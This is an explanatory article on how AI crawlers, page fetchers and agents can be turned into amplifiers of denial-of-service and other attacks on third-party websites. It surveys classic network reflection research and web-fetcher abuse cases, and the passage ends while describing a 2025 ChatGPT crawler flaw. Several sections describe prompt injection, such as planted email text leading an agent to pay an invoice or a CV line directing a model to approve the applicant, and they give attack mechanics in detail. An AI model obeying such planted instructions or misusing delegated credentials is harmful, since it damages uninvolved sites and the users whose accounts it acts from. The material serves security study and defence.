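# AI agents and crawlers as amplifiers of attacks on third parties

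## What does it mean for an AI agent or crawler to amplify an attack?

AI companies run programs that visit websites, mailboxes and accounts belonging to other people. Some of these programs collect pages in bulk to train a model or build a search index. Others fetch a single page because a user asked about it, and newer ones fill in forms, send messages and buy things. An attacker who can steer such a program can use it against a third party, and may gain more traffic, trust or capacity to act than the attacker has alone. Security engineers call this amplification, a term they already use for attacks that flood a target with data by way of other people's servers. Those attacks usually aim at denial of service, which means making a website or network unavailable by exhausting its bandwidth, its computing power or its owner's budget.

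Suppose a man finds a cake recipe on a small bakery's website and pastes the link into an AI assistant, asking whether the recipe works without eggs. The company that runs the assistant, called its operator, uses a program to download the page from the bakery's server and pass the text to the model, which writes an answer. The bakery has no contract with the operator and doesn't know the man. Its server log records the operator's network address instead of the man's.

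This arrangement is older than AI assistants. *Uses and Abuses of Server-Side Requests* (Pellegrino, Catakoglu and colleagues, 2016) describes it in social networks that preview links, office suites that import pictures and online tools that check documents. A client sends a web address to a service, which fetches the content from an outside server and returns it, or something made from it, to the client. The paper also identifies the weakness in this arrangement, which is that a user who can freely choose the address controls where the service sends its request.

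If an attacker took the man's place, the AI company would become an *intermediary*, a system that the attack passes through but that neither the attacker nor the victim runs. An intermediary that will send traffic to any target its caller picks is a *reflector*. If the target receives more traffic than the attacker sent, the reflector is also an *amplifier*. The first two terms are standard in network security. MITRE's *Network Denial of Service*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, applies them to servers that answer requests carrying a forged sender address.

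*Amplification Hell* (Rossow, 2014) assumes an attacker who cannot control or configure the amplifiers and uses only services that are open to anybody. The same condition applies to an attacker who works through an AI company. They don't have to break into the company's systems, and may need only an ordinary account or a web page that those systems will read. Rossow's attacker must also forge the sender field of a request, writing in the victim's address so that the reply goes there. An attacker using a page fetcher can skip this step, because the fetcher takes a destination as its normal input.

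### Crawlers, fetchers and agents

A *crawler* collects web pages in bulk, on its operator's schedule. OpenAI runs GPTBot to collect training data and OAI-SearchBot for search, and Anthropic runs ClaudeBot and Claude-SearchBot for the same two purposes. A crawler can read many of a site's pages in a short time. The operator sets the speed, and Anthropic has committed to limiting the disruption and supports a setting that lets site owners slow its crawlers.

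A *user-triggered fetcher* (the term is Google's) retrieves a page because a person asked for something. In the bakery's log it might appear as ChatGPT-User or Claude-User. Site owners use a file called robots.txt to list what automated visitors may read, but operators disagree about whether it binds these fetchers. Google's generally ignore it because a person requested the page. OpenAI says the file's rules may not apply, for much the same reason, while Anthropic says that all its bots honour it. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, point out that such a program fetches on demand for one user, as a browser does, but hands the page to software. They cite figures from Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for many websites, showing that these fetches grew more than 15-fold on its network over 2025. Of the programs in this section, the fetcher comes closest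 to a classic reflector, because an outsider chooses its destination directly. It reads one page, or several at once if the question requires it.

An *agent* takes actions with tools, such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a test website and had seven browsing agents book a flight, shop and write a reply in a forum. All seven completed every task, typically within three minutes. An agent can therefore submit and post as well as read, and with other tools it can email strangers or run programs that contact other machines. Reading uses a third-party site's bandwidth and computing power, whereas a false booking or a forged complaint leaves a record that somebody has to find and undo.

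The categories are not clearly separated. Google lists its agent, which navigates the web and performs actions on request, among its user-triggered fetchers, while Anthropic documents its hosted browsers separately from its fetcher.

### What the attacker gains

According to Rossow, network reflection appeals to attackers for three reasons. It hides the attacker's identity, because the victim receives traffic from the amplifiers. It lets an attacker with one internet connection launch an attack from many places at once. It also directs much more traffic at the victim than the attacker has to send.

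That last advantage, *volume*, applies to AI systems in nearly the same way, since one message to an assistant may set off many requests to a website. Ryba, Orlinski and colleagues (2015), in *Amplification and DRDoS Attack Defense*, add a less obvious advantage, that the attacker never receives the replies and so uses no download capacity on them. Someone who sends a page fetcher to a victim's site has the same advantage, because the fetcher's operator downloads the pages.

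AI agents and crawlers can disguise an attacker better than a network reflector can. A reflector hides the attacker behind a stranger, whereas website owners recognize large AI companies and often want to admit their traffic. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish the network addresses that their programs use, and Wang and colleagues describe how some sites keep lists of known AI traffic to let through. A match with such a list is good evidence that a request came from the company's machines, but it doesn't show who wanted the request made. An attacker who gets the company to send it therefore has a *borrowed identity*. Agents that run on a user's own computer give the attacker a different identity, that of an ordinary visitor, because their traffic comes from a home connection.

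AI agents can give an attacker *reach*, the chance to attack from many sources at once by having many people's agents act together. The attacker does this through prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI reads and written so that the AI follows it as an instruction. If a thousand people's agents read the same page and some of them follow its instructions, each of those agents acts from its owner's accounts, with whatever permissions that owner has granted.

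An attacker can have one of these gains without the others. A single form sent from a trusted address doesn't multiply the attacker's traffic, but it may pass a filter that would have stopped the attacker. A thousand agents that each send one email may not strain a mail server, but they can overwhelm the person who has to read the messages.

### Counting the multiplication

Two ratios express volume:

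bandwidth amplification factor = bytes that reach the victim ÷ bytes the attacker sent to the reflector

request amplification factor = requests that reach the victim ÷ requests the attacker sent to the intermediary

The bandwidth factor comes from Rossow, who counted only the payload of each packet. Ryba and colleagues also include the headers and padding, so their figure for the same attack differs somewhat. Rossow also compared the number of packets reaching the victim with the number the attacker sent. This measure is the closest precursor to the request factor. Pellegrino and colleagues made a similar distinction for web services between "request amplifiers", which increase the number of requests, and "data amplifiers", which increase their size.

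An attack's bandwidth and request amplification factors can differ considerably. For example, if an attacker sends an AI service one request of 2,000 bytes, and the service then makes 50 requests of 600 bytes each to a victim's website, the victim receives 30,000 bytes. The bandwidth amplification factor is 30,000 ÷ 2,000 = 15, and the request amplification factor is 50 ÷ 1 = 50.

Both numbers leave out most of the load, which is the data the victim's server sends in reply. A network flood sends large amounts of data to the victim, whereas web requests are small and the pages returned are much larger. If a page weighs 400,000 bytes, those 50 requests make the server send 20 megabytes, or 10,000 times what the attacker sent. An attacker repeating this ten times a second needs 160 kilobits per second of upload, which almost any phone can supply. The victim would have to send 1.6 gigabits per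 second, more than a one-gigabit server connection can carry. The request factor is therefore the better guide for AI fetchers, provided one also knows how much load each request puts on the site that answers it.

The factor can also fall below one. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep pages they have fetched and reuse them for other users' questions, so a hundred questions about the same page may send the site only one request. This reuse doesn't reduce the number of requests when each question is about a different page.

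### The confused deputy

Older computer security theory calls borrowed identity the confused deputy problem. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates it with what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers had given the company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, permission to write to a protected directory so it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

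Hardy traced the accident to the compiler holding some rights from the company and others from the user, with no way to indicate which it was using for which file. A check for forbidden names would not have fixed this, because other sensitive files existed and some users had good reason to write in that directory. His remedy was the *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would have to supply a token for the output file, and a user without rights to the billing records would not have one for them.

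A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. A page fetcher's powers are its operator's bandwidth and reputation. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')* covers the case where a product forwards a request to an external party without sufficiently preserving where the request came from, and so appears to be its source. Tymshare had good reason to repair Hardy's compiler because it destroyed the company's own records, but when a fetcher floods a bakery's website with requests, the bakery bears the loss and cannot repair the fetcher.

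The confused deputy problem is harder to fix when the deputy is an AI agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) names three differences from the classic case: the program's decisions depend on its prompt and partly on chance; authority passes along a chain of people, companies, sub-agents and services; and the hostile request arrives as text inside a document, an email or a tool's output. In the paper's example, a user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that calls for a payment. The agent passes the task to a finance sub-agent without the restriction that it may only read. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The service at the end of the chain can verify the caller, but it cannot tell that the instruction came from a stranger's email. The loss here falls on the agent's own side, but it would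 fall on an outsider if the planted text called for a complaint to a public office or a bad review of a restaurant.

It is disputed whether developers can fully fix such a deputy. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable". A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, and nothing in that process separates an instruction from the material it applies to. A model can therefore follow a line hidden in a job applicant's CV that tells it to approve the applicant. David C concludes that developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only limit what an inherently confusable one can do.

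That argument is strong for agents, which decide what to do by reading. It applies much less to a fetcher that sends fifty requests because nobody set a limit, since ordinary code controls the number of requests and can cap it. The flaw in ChatGPT's crawler made public in 2025 was of this simpler kind.

### Neighbouring problems

Some attacks target the AI service itself, for instance by giving it a page that takes far more computation than usual to process. The service's operator is then the victim, and has both the motive and the means to defend itself. Pellegrino and colleagues treat this as a separate risk from attacks on the outside server. The two can overlap, because some of the denial-of-service attacks in their classification strain both the service and the outside server.

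Criminals also run their own AI tools. Wang and colleagues mention their use for large-scale scraping, trying out stolen passwords, buying up scarce goods for resale and solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to block programs. The damage may be large, but these attackers don't use anyone else's fetcher, so a cap at a reputable AI company would not slow them down.

AI crawlers also create load in normal operation, without any attacker. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that requests from GPTBot rose 147% between July 2024 and July 2025, and those from Meta's crawler 843%. Growth rates are of little use for judging how much load a given site can handle. Chen and colleagues describe a more useful case, that of Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia. Wikimedia keeps copies of pages in regional caches, but AI crawlers disproportionately request pages that people rarely read.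 Those requests miss the caches and go to the main data centres, so a crawler's request can take more resources to answer than a reader's.

A bakery whose website runs on one rented server has no data centres to fall back on, as Wikimedia does. Wang and colleagues warn that frequent crawling can use up enough bandwidth to make a site hard for people to reach. If routine crawling can do that by accident, an attacker may not need a large amplification factor to do it on purpose. The bakery's owner would also struggle to tell an attack from routine crawling, since both fill the log with requests from a well-known AI company.

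## How do network amplification attacks work, and how are they measured?

Attackers were using other people's servers to flood victims with traffic long before AI companies ran servers. According to Ryba and colleagues, AusCERT, an Australian computer emergency team, warned in 1999 that attackers could make domain name system (DNS) servers send large amounts of data to a victim. These servers translate names such as example.com into network addresses, and many of them answer requests from anyone. Researchers have since measured how much such servers multiply traffic, how many there are and how often attackers use them, and they disagree most about the last.

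### Forging the sender's address

Every packet on the internet carries the sender's address and the destination's. The sending machine fills in both, so its owner can make it write someone else's address as the sender. A network can check the packets that leave it and drop those with a false sender address, a practice called source address validation, but many networks don't. *Grey Rhino Warning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements in which 21.4% of networks let forged packets out under IPv4, the older addressing system, and 25.9% under its successor, IPv6.

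A false sender address is of little use over TCP, the protocol that carries most web pages. TCP opens each connection with a handshake, in which the server replies to the client's first packet with a number that the client must send back before the server sends any content. If an attacker gives the bakery's address as the sender, that number goes to the bakery and the attacker cannot continue. Rossow points out that the server's reply is no larger than the packet that prompted it, so he left TCP out of his study. However, Hu and colleagues cite work showing that some filtering devices inside networks send large replies without waiting for a handshake.

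UDP, the other common protocol, has no handshake. A client sends a question in a single packet, and the server sends its answer to whatever address the packet gives as the sender. This saves time in short exchanges such as looking up a domain name, but the server has no evidence of where the question came from. Designers can add their own check on top of UDP, but they often haven't. CISA's *UDP-Based Amplification Attacks*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, lists 19 protocols that attackers could exploit.

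An attacker can flood the bakery by collecting a list of public servers that send long replies to short requests, then sending each server such a request with the bakery's address as the sender. The servers send their replies to the bakery, filling its internet connection until customers' requests no longer get through. One rented machine is usually enough for the attack, because it sends only the short requests.

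The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to set their clocks, shows how large the multiplication can be. Many time servers supported a debugging request that returned details of the machines that had recently contacted them. Rossow found that a request of 8 bytes could bring back as many as 100 packets of 440 bytes each:

100 × 440 ÷ 8 = 5,500

Most servers had fewer clients to report, and the average factor was 556.9. Both this average and the factor of 5,500 for a full reply leave out packet headers, which matter when the request is so small. Hu and colleagues include the headers, which add 62 bytes to every packet on an IPv6 network. The request then grows from 8 bytes to 70, and the factor for the same full reply falls to about 717. This lower figure is closer to what an attacker saves in practice, because an internet connection has to carry the headers too.

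DNS servers multiply traffic less, but there are more of them. Their answers over UDP used to be limited to 512 bytes. A later extension allowed 4,096 bytes, and the digital signatures that protect DNS records against tampering made many answers longer. Attackers therefore query domain names with many signed records, often those of US government agencies. One widely used name belonged to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which had no part in the attacks.

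### Rossow's measurements

Before Rossow's 2014 study, engineers knew that DNS and a few other protocols could amplify traffic, but nobody had surveyed the rest. He read the specifications and source code of popular UDP services, reverse-engineered some malware, and found 14 protocols that attackers could use. Five are used to run networks, two are obsolete test services, two belong to file-sharing systems, and two belong to online games. The other three connect the hijacked computers in botnets, and an attacker could draw large replies from those computers without controlling them.

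He counted the amplifiers in several ways. For services that listen at a fixed port, he sent requests to one million addresses chosen at random from the 2.6 billion in use, and counted each machine that answered as about 2,600. A scan took 65 seconds on average. This method gives only rough estimates for rare services. His estimate of 89,000 servers for CharGen, an old protocol that returns arbitrary characters, is based on 34 machines. For file-sharing systems and botnets, he asked known members for their neighbours' addresses, then asked those neighbours for theirs, and stopped after an hour. For games, he downloaded the published lists of servers.

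To compute the factors, Rossow looked for the request with the largest reply relative to its own size, sent it to every amplifier he had found and averaged the results. An attacker could make the same measurements and use only the best machines, so Rossow also gave averages for the most productive half and tenth of the amplifiers. The table shows seven of the protocols.

| Protocol | Ordinary use | Amplifiers found or estimated | Average factor | Average factor, top tenth |
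|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTP | setting clocks | 1,451,000 | 556.9 | 4,670 |
| CharGen | testing (obsolete) | 89,000 | 358.8 | not calculated |
| Quake 3 | online games | 1,059 | 63.9 | 82.8 |
| SSDP | finding devices on a local network | 3,704,000 | 30.8 | 75.9 |
| DNS (servers open to anybody) | looking up names | 7,782,000 | 28.7 | 64.1 |
| SNMP | monitoring network equipment | 4,832,000 | 6.3 | 11.3 |
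| BitTorrent | file sharing | 5,067,000 | 3.8 | 10.3 |

The amplification factors ranged from 3.8 to 4,670. At the highest factor, an attacker needs about 0.02% of the bandwidth that reaches the victim. In the summer of 2013, Rossow saw little sign that attackers were looking for time servers. In early 2014, an attack through 4,529 time servers reached nearly 400 gigabits per second, according to Ryba and colleagues.

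Attackers reached a much higher factor in February 2018 by abusing memcached, a program that websites use to keep frequently used data in memory. Some owners had left it open to the internet, so an attacker could store a long answer there and then request it with the victim's address as the sender. Cloudflare's *Memcrashed* (2018) records a 15-byte request that produced a 750-kilobyte reply, a factor of 51,200. By the end of that month, Cloudflare had seen floods of up to 260 gigabits per second, from only 5,729 addresses in all. Another memcached attack that year, on the code-sharing site GitHub, peaked at 1.35 terabits per second, according to Hu and colleagues.

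Forster, in *CVE-2022-26143*, described an office telephone system with a test function that could in theory break even that record, returning 2.2 billion times as many bytes as it received. About 2,600 of these systems were exposed. Each could carry out only one command at a time and would have needed about 14 hours to send the full reply, at just under 400 megabits per second. The largest attack Forster reported using these systems reached 23 gigabits per second, less than 2% of the peak at GitHub. The amplification factor measures how much effort the attacker saves, but the size of the flood also depends on how many amplifiers there are and how fast each can send.

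### What scans miss

A modern scanner can try every IPv4 address in under an hour, and organisations such as Shadowserver use scans to warn the owners of open servers. These scans overlook transparent forwarders, the devices studied in *Forward to Hell?* (Koch, Dolzmann and colleagues, 2025). Transparent forwarders, many of them misconfigured routers, pass a DNS query on to a larger server without replacing the sender's address, so the larger server replies directly to that address. A scanner that queries a forwarder therefore gets its answer from a different machine, and common scanning programs don't connect the two. *Transparent Forwarders* (2021) put these devices at 26% of the open DNS machines on the internet, and *Forward to Hell?* puts them at about 30%. Scanners could find them with little extra work by matching each answer to its query.

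The omission matters because these devices are useful to attackers. A forwarder never carries the long answer, so even a weak router can contribute to a large flood. In tests, Koch and colleagues got more than 14 times as much traffic through transparent forwarders as through ordinary ones. Most forwarders pass their questions to Google or Cloudflare, whose DNS services run in many locations and limit requests at each one. An attacker who spreads questions over forwarders in different regions can reach many of these locations and get more answers than any single one would allow.

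IPv6 has 2⁹⁶ times as many addresses as IPv4, so nobody can test them all. Hu and colleagues searched for vulnerable networks instead. They identified 4,460 networks that accepted packets with forged sender addresses, tested about 47 million active addresses inside them, and found working amplifiers in 3,507 of those networks. Nobody knows how many more amplifiers there are at untested addresses.

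Even a perfect scan would show only which machines attackers could use, not which ones they do use. Koch and colleagues note that most attacks involve between 10 and 1,000 reflectors, out of about 1.7 million open DNS machines.

### Decoys and the Cambridge study

Researchers have long observed attacks by monitoring blocks of unused addresses, known as network telescopes. If an attacker floods a server with packets that carry random forged sender addresses, some of the server's replies go to those unused addresses. *The Age of DDoScovery* (2024) explains that this seldom works for reflection attacks because the attacker forges the victim's address instead of random ones, so all the replies go to the victim.

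A decoy, or honeypot, gets around this by posing as an amplifier. When an attacker includes it in an attack, the forged sender address identifies the victim. In *1000 days of UDP amplification DDoS attacks*, the largest early study of this kind, Thomas, Clayton and Beresford ran a median of 65 decoys from July 2014, eventually imitating eight protocols. Each decoy answered a few packets so that attackers would find it and add it to their lists. To avoid helping them, it stopped replying once more than a handful of packets arrived with the same sender address, and alerted the other decoys, which did the same. Victims may have received slightly less traffic as a result, because attackers sent some of their packets to machines that didn't answer.

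Thomas and colleagues counted an attack when any one decoy received more than five packets aimed at the same victim through the same protocol, and treated it as over after 15 minutes without another such packet. In 1,010 days they recorded 5.18 million attacks, half of which lasted less than 11 minutes. NTP accounted for about half of the attacks but 93% of the packets. Most of the attacks came from booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks cheaply, and the typical customer was an online gamer attacking another player.

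They also estimated how many attacks they had missed, with a method that ecologists use to count fish. An ecologist marks one catch, returns it to the lake, and sees how many marked fish turn up in the next. The researchers divided their decoys into two groups and compared what each had seen:

estimated total = attacks seen by group A × attacks seen by group B ÷ attacks seen by both

If one group recorded 900 attacks in a day, the other recorded 800, and 720 appeared in both records, the estimated total would be 900 × 800 ÷ 720 = 1,000. By this method, the decoys observed an estimated 85.1% to 96.6% of attacks, with the lowest share for DNS and the highest for NTP.

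The calculation assumes that every attack has some chance of reaching the decoys. An attacker whose list contains none of them leaves no trace in either group, so the estimate cannot account for it. Thomas and colleagues tested their result against leaked records from booters. They had seen 91% of the NTP attacks by one large booter, Vdos, but only 2% of its DNS attacks. For a smaller booter, they had seen 14% of the NTP attacks.

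Decoys performed worse in a later study. Nawrocki, Kristoff and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, compared three months of data from the same Cambridge platform with alerts from a company that supplies equipment for blocking attacks. The decoys had registered at most 11% of the NTP attacks in the company's alerts, and 4% of those using LDAP, a protocol for looking up users and devices in a directory. Counting every stray packet as an attack barely improved the match, because most of the victims had never appeared in the decoys' data. Decoys limit their replies for ethical reasons, so they amplify poorly and attackers have a reason to leave them off their lists. Attackers can also avoid detection by spreading their requests across many amplifiers. Nawrocki and colleagues calculated that a five-minute NTP attack of one gigabit per second, shared among all 2.3 million known amplifiers, would need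 only about two requests to each, too few to trigger any of the detection rules they examined.

Their data come from one company's customers in the winter of 2021–22, so they don't show what share of attacks the decoys recorded between 2014 and 2017, but leaked booter records from that earlier period support the same conclusion. The range of 85.1% to 96.6% is best read as coverage of attackers who used the decoys at all, and the 5.18 million attacks as a minimum.

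Companies that filter traffic to their customers can see attacks whichever amplifier the attacker chooses, but only attacks on those customers. Their figures show how quickly attackers change methods. Cloudflare (2026) recorded a 580% rise between the first and second quarters of 2026 in attacks through CLDAP, the UDP version of LDAP. In the third quarter these attacks almost vanished, while DNS amplification rose by 215% to 3.43% of the 18.2 million network-layer attacks Cloudflare blocked, or roughly 620,000 attacks.

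### How a web fetcher differs

An attacker can direct a web fetcher at a target from any ordinary internet connection by giving it the target's URL. Forster argues that network reflection would be impossible if every network validated sender addresses, but validation would not stop attacks through fetchers, because every packet in them carries a genuine sender address.

The attacker completes a normal TCP handshake with the fetcher's operator, and the fetcher then completes one with the bakery's server. The operator can log which account or address asked for the page. A DNS server used in an attack has no such record, because the requests it received gave the victim's address as the sender. Investigators must then trace the forged packets back through one network after another, so in 2018 Cloudflare asked internet providers to help find who had sent the memcached requests. With a fetcher,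 an investigator may need only the operator's log, if the operator keeps one and is willing to search it for a stranger. The log may still lead only to a throwaway account, or to an innocent user whose assistant read a planted instruction.

Amplification attacks that use web requests are harder to detect. Rossow found victims in one internet provider's traffic by looking for machines that received large replies to requests they had never sent. That test doesn't work for websites, because normal web visits are also unsolicited. Web attacks are also harder to block. A network can stop some reflection attacks by refusing a protocol that isn't needed on the open internet, as many appear to have done with SSDP, but a website can't refuse web requests without turning away its customers.

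A fetcher's amplification factor is easier to measure than a time server's, because a researcher can point the fetcher at their own website and count the requests that arrive, without scanning the internet or forging an address. Real attacks are harder to count. A decoy could imitate a small link-preview service, but it couldn't pass for a large AI company's fetcher, which attackers would value for its known addresses. A website's log records the requests but not who prompted them, so a reliable count would have to come from the fetcher operators' records.

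## How can a service that fetches web addresses be made to flood a stranger's site?

A service that fetches web pages will normally fetch whatever address it receives. One fetch does the bakery no harm, so an attacker has to make one service send many requests or find many services that will each send a few. People had done both with ordinary web software by 2014, years before AI assistants began opening links. Those older cases are better documented than the one involving ChatGPT, and some caused outages.

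### WordPress pingbacks

WordPress, a program for running blogs and other websites, has a feature called the pingback. When one blog links to an article on another, it sends the other blog a notice. The blog that receives the notice downloads the page named in it to check that the link is there. Anyone could send a notice naming any page on the internet, so an attacker could make a blog download the bakery's home page by claiming that the page linked to it.

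In March 2014 attackers did this with more than 162,000 WordPress blogs, which together sent hundreds of requests a second to one popular website (Help Net Security, *Over 162,000 WordPress sites exploited in DDoS attack*). The flood knocked the site offline, and when it continued, the hosting company shut the site down too. *Wordpress "Pingback" DDoS Attacks* (Ullrich, 2014) notes that the attacker added random characters to the end of the victim's address. This made each request appear to be for a new page, so the victim's server had to build the page again instead of sending a stored copy. In the same week, attackers used more than 42,000 blogs against KrebsOnSecurity (2014), a news site about computer crime.

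Ullrich doubted that pingbacks multiplied traffic much. Each notice led to about one request, a request amplification factor of one. The attacker gained a disguise and a very large number of sources, which matter more than they may seem to. In a later attack that Sucuri's *WordPress Sites Leveraged in Layer 7 DDoS Campaigns* (2016) describes, 26,000 blogs sent one website between 10,000 and 11,000 requests a second, with peaks of almost 20,000, from one in the afternoon until at least midnight. Divided among the blogs, that comes to

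10,500 ÷ 26,000 ≈ 0.4 requests per second from each

A firewall that limits each sender separately would let this traffic through, because each sender requests one page every two and a half seconds, an ordinary rate for a visitor.

Threatpost reported that a patch was unlikely because the pingback was a default WordPress feature and not a flaw, but developers made changes within weeks. According to Post Status' *Akismet releases update address pingback vulnerability reports*, Akismet, a spam filter for WordPress, began checking a notice for spam before the blog fetched anything. It also added the sender's network address to the blog's request. WordPress soon adopted the second change, which nacin proposed in *Forward pingback IP during pingback verification* so that blogs would no longer hide where a request came from.

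The blogs still fetched pages for strangers, but the victim's log now recorded the stranger's address. Sucuri published a log sample in which requests from seven blogs showed only two sender addresses, both in the same small block of rented servers. Sucuri thought the change had made pingback attacks less popular, but in early 2016 they still made up 13% of the attacks it tracked on its clients. It attributed this to website owners rarely reading that part of their logs. An attacker can also send the notices through someone else's machine, so that the log records that machine's address instead.

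### Google's spreadsheets and Facebook's notes

An attacker who uses a large company's fetcher doesn't need to find thousands of blogs. The Hacker News' *DDoS Attack Using Google Plus Servers* (2011) described a script that used the preview functions in Google's social network to make Google's servers request files from any website. One of these functions passed the caller's network address on to the target, but another left only Google's addresses in the target's log.

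The following year, Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University, accidentally did something similar to himself. McMillan (2012), in *Oops! Amazon Web Services Customer Unleashes ‘Denial of Money’ Attack*, reports that he put thumbnails of 25,000 pictures into a Google spreadsheet. The thumbnails linked to the original files, which he stored with Amazon, paying by the amount of data downloaded. Google's servers downloaded the pictures repeatedly, and by the time Ipeirotis noticed, his bill was $1,177.76 and growing by $50 to $100 an hour. Security Affairs explains that Google treated addresses in a personal document as private and so kept no copies of the files, which meant that it downloaded them again every time someone viewed the spreadsheet. Amazon's servers coped with the load, so the harm was only financial.

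In 2014 Chaman Thapa, a software developer, showed that an attacker could produce the same effect on purpose. iGuRu's *Use Google for DDoS on any site* gives the example of a 10-megabyte file on the target's website. If 1,000 spreadsheet cells each refer to that file through a slightly different address, Google's fetcher downloads it 1,000 times, and the target sends 10 gigabytes.

Thapa found the same weakness in Notes, a blogging feature on Facebook. Facebook kept copies of the pictures in notes, which should have limited it to one download per picture. But it identified each picture by its full address, so adding meaningless characters to the address caused another download. One note could hold more than 1,000 such addresses. HackingHOst's *Using Facebook Notes to DDoS any website* (2014), a repost of Thapa's own account, reports two tests Thapa ran against a server he had rented. Using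 browsers on three laptops, he made the server send out more than 400 megabits per second for two to three hours. Using a script, he reached about 895 megabits per second, as 112 Facebook servers fetched a 13-megabyte document more than 180,000 times. The rented server shared a connection of one gigabit per second, which may have limited the traffic in the second test.

Thapa told Seebacher (2014), in *How Hackers Can Use Facebook, Google to Crash Your Website*, that an attacker would need to send Facebook about 20 megabits per second to make it download several hundred from the target. This multiplies traffic much less than a time server does, but most small websites could not sustain that rate for long.

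Thapa reported the Notes flaw to Facebook on 3 March 2014. Facebook first replied that the requests would only produce "page not found" errors and so could not do much harm. After his tests it accepted that the problem was real, but on 11 April it declined to fix it, saying that nothing would protect small websites without making the feature considerably worse for users. A spokesperson confirmed this account to Threatpost. Google classed the spreadsheet flaw as a brute-force attack, which its reward programme for security researchers did not cover. Seebacher reported that Google had a fix but had not confirmed whether it was in use.

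Two months later Facebook received a similar report and responded differently. It had recently let administrators of Facebook pages refresh the links they shared, and each refresh made Facebook download the linked picture again. SecurityWeek's *Facebook Flaw Enabled Users to Launch Powerful DDoS Attacks* reports that Teofil Cojocariu, a Romanian researcher, used this to draw 934 megabits per second from his own server, again close to its connection's limit. He reported the flaw on 13 June, and Facebook had introduced its first limits by 28 June. It later capped such traffic at 600 kilobits per second, less than a thousandth of what he had measured, and paid him $500.

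The cap makes Facebook's answer to Thapa harder to accept, because the company could limit how much its servers downloaded from one website and put a first version in place in 15 days. Facebook could have argued that this limit would annoy fewer people, since a refresh button for administrators matters less than pictures in everybody's notes.

### Link previews on Mastodon

Mastodon is a social network made up of thousands of separately run servers that pass posts to one another. When a post contains a link, each server that receives it fetches the linked page, and often a picture, to show its users a preview. The servers don't share previews, so they all fetch the same page at about the same time. Users have complained about this since 2017.

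In *Request Amplification in Mastodon*, Partridge measured the effect by posting one link to a personal website. The site received 381 requests within two minutes. After a friend on a larger server shared the post, 761 more arrived over the next two minutes, at up to 35 a second. In all, the post of about 3 kilobytes led to 1,147 requests and made the site send 114.7 megabytes, or 36,704 times the post's size.

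About 500 of the network's 11,000 servers had taken part. If all of them had fetched the page at the same rate, the total would have been

1,147 × 11,000 ÷ 500 ≈ 25,000 requests

A participant in a later discussion among developers gave a similar figure for a widely shared post, up to 30,000 requests within a minute.

These bursts take real websites offline without any attacker. Das (2024) writes in *Please Don't Share Our Links on Mastodon* that It's FOSS, a news site about open-source software, stopped responding for a couple of minutes whenever it posted a link to its 15,000 Mastodon followers. The site used Cloudflare's protection and had coped with sudden crowds from Google News and Reddit. Partridge agreed that Mastodon should change its previews, but blamed the outages mainly on how the site was built. Partridge's own website consisted of finished pages that a very cheap computer could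 have served, and it was never in danger. A site that assembles each page from a database does far more work per request, so the same burst can overwhelm it. If the bakery's site ran on WordPress, it would probably work this way.

Partridge had seen no credible evidence that anyone had used Mastodon's previews to attack a site, though doing so would be free and take little skill.

A fix has been slow to arrive. In 2024 The Register reported that Mastodon had postponed its full fix from version 4.3 to version 4.4, with a partial measure in place to reduce the load. *FEP-8967*, a proposal for Mastodon and compatible networks, would let the server where a post originates send a finished preview along with the link. Other servers could then show that preview without contacting the website, though any server that didn't trust the preview could still fetch the page itself. When Mastodon began adopting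 the format in version 4.5, it planned only to mark which link should get a preview, and had no plans to send the preview itself. Mastodon (2026) announced further support in version 4.7, which it says will eventually let users choose which of several links gets a preview, but that would not reduce the load on the linked website.

### A test of 68 services

Researchers had found most of these flaws one at a time. For a 2016 study, Pellegrino and colleagues systematically tested 68 popular web applications that fetch addresses for their users, looking for weaknesses. They wrote a program that gave each application addresses to fetch and recorded what arrived at servers they controlled.

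Only 14 of the 68 services had no flaw. An attacker could abuse the other 54 in some way, though elsewhere the paper gives that number as 52 or 50. Most of the flaws were unrelated to flooding. In 47 services, the flaw leaked information, so an outsider could time the replies or read the error messages to learn which machines were running and what they offered.

The researchers classed one of the 68 services as an amplifier. It accepted compressed requests and unpacked them, which can increase the amount of data sent to a victim about a thousandfold. None of the tests they list counted how many fetches a single call could trigger, so their program would have missed a weakness like the one in Facebook Notes. Their result is therefore a poor guide to how many services could multiply requests.

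Four services had a different weakness. They would run program code from pages they fetched, and such code can make a browser send about 3,000 requests a second. Pellegrino and colleagues worked out how an attacker could combine one of these services with an amplifier to flood any website. They confirmed that the necessary parts existed but didn't carry out the attack, for ethical reasons.

The researchers then reported the flaws to the developers. Of the eight services that failed to check addresses properly, six fixed the problem, which the researchers attribute to greater awareness of that kind of flaw. Only five of the services that leaked information fixed the leak. Some developers said they preferred to watch for abuse, which the researchers thought might catch large attacks but would miss small ones.

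### The ChatGPT crawler flaw

In January 2025 Benjamin Flesch, a German security researcher, found that anyone could make OpenAI's servers send a burst of requests to a website of their choice. His advisory, dated 10 January, is preserved as the AI Incident Database's *Report 4541* (2025). The flaw was in an interface behind the ChatGPT website that accepted a list of web addresses from other programs. OpenAI's servers then fetched each address on the list.

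OpenAI had set no maximum length for the list, so one message could contain thousands of web addresses. Its software did not check whether several of them led to the same page, and such duplicates are easy to disguise because the same address can be written in many ways. It also didn't limit how many connections it opened to one website. It began fetching the pages as soon as the message arrived, sending requests in parallel from several ranges of IP addresses in Microsoft's data centres, where OpenAI rented servers. The sender needed no account and no help from a user.

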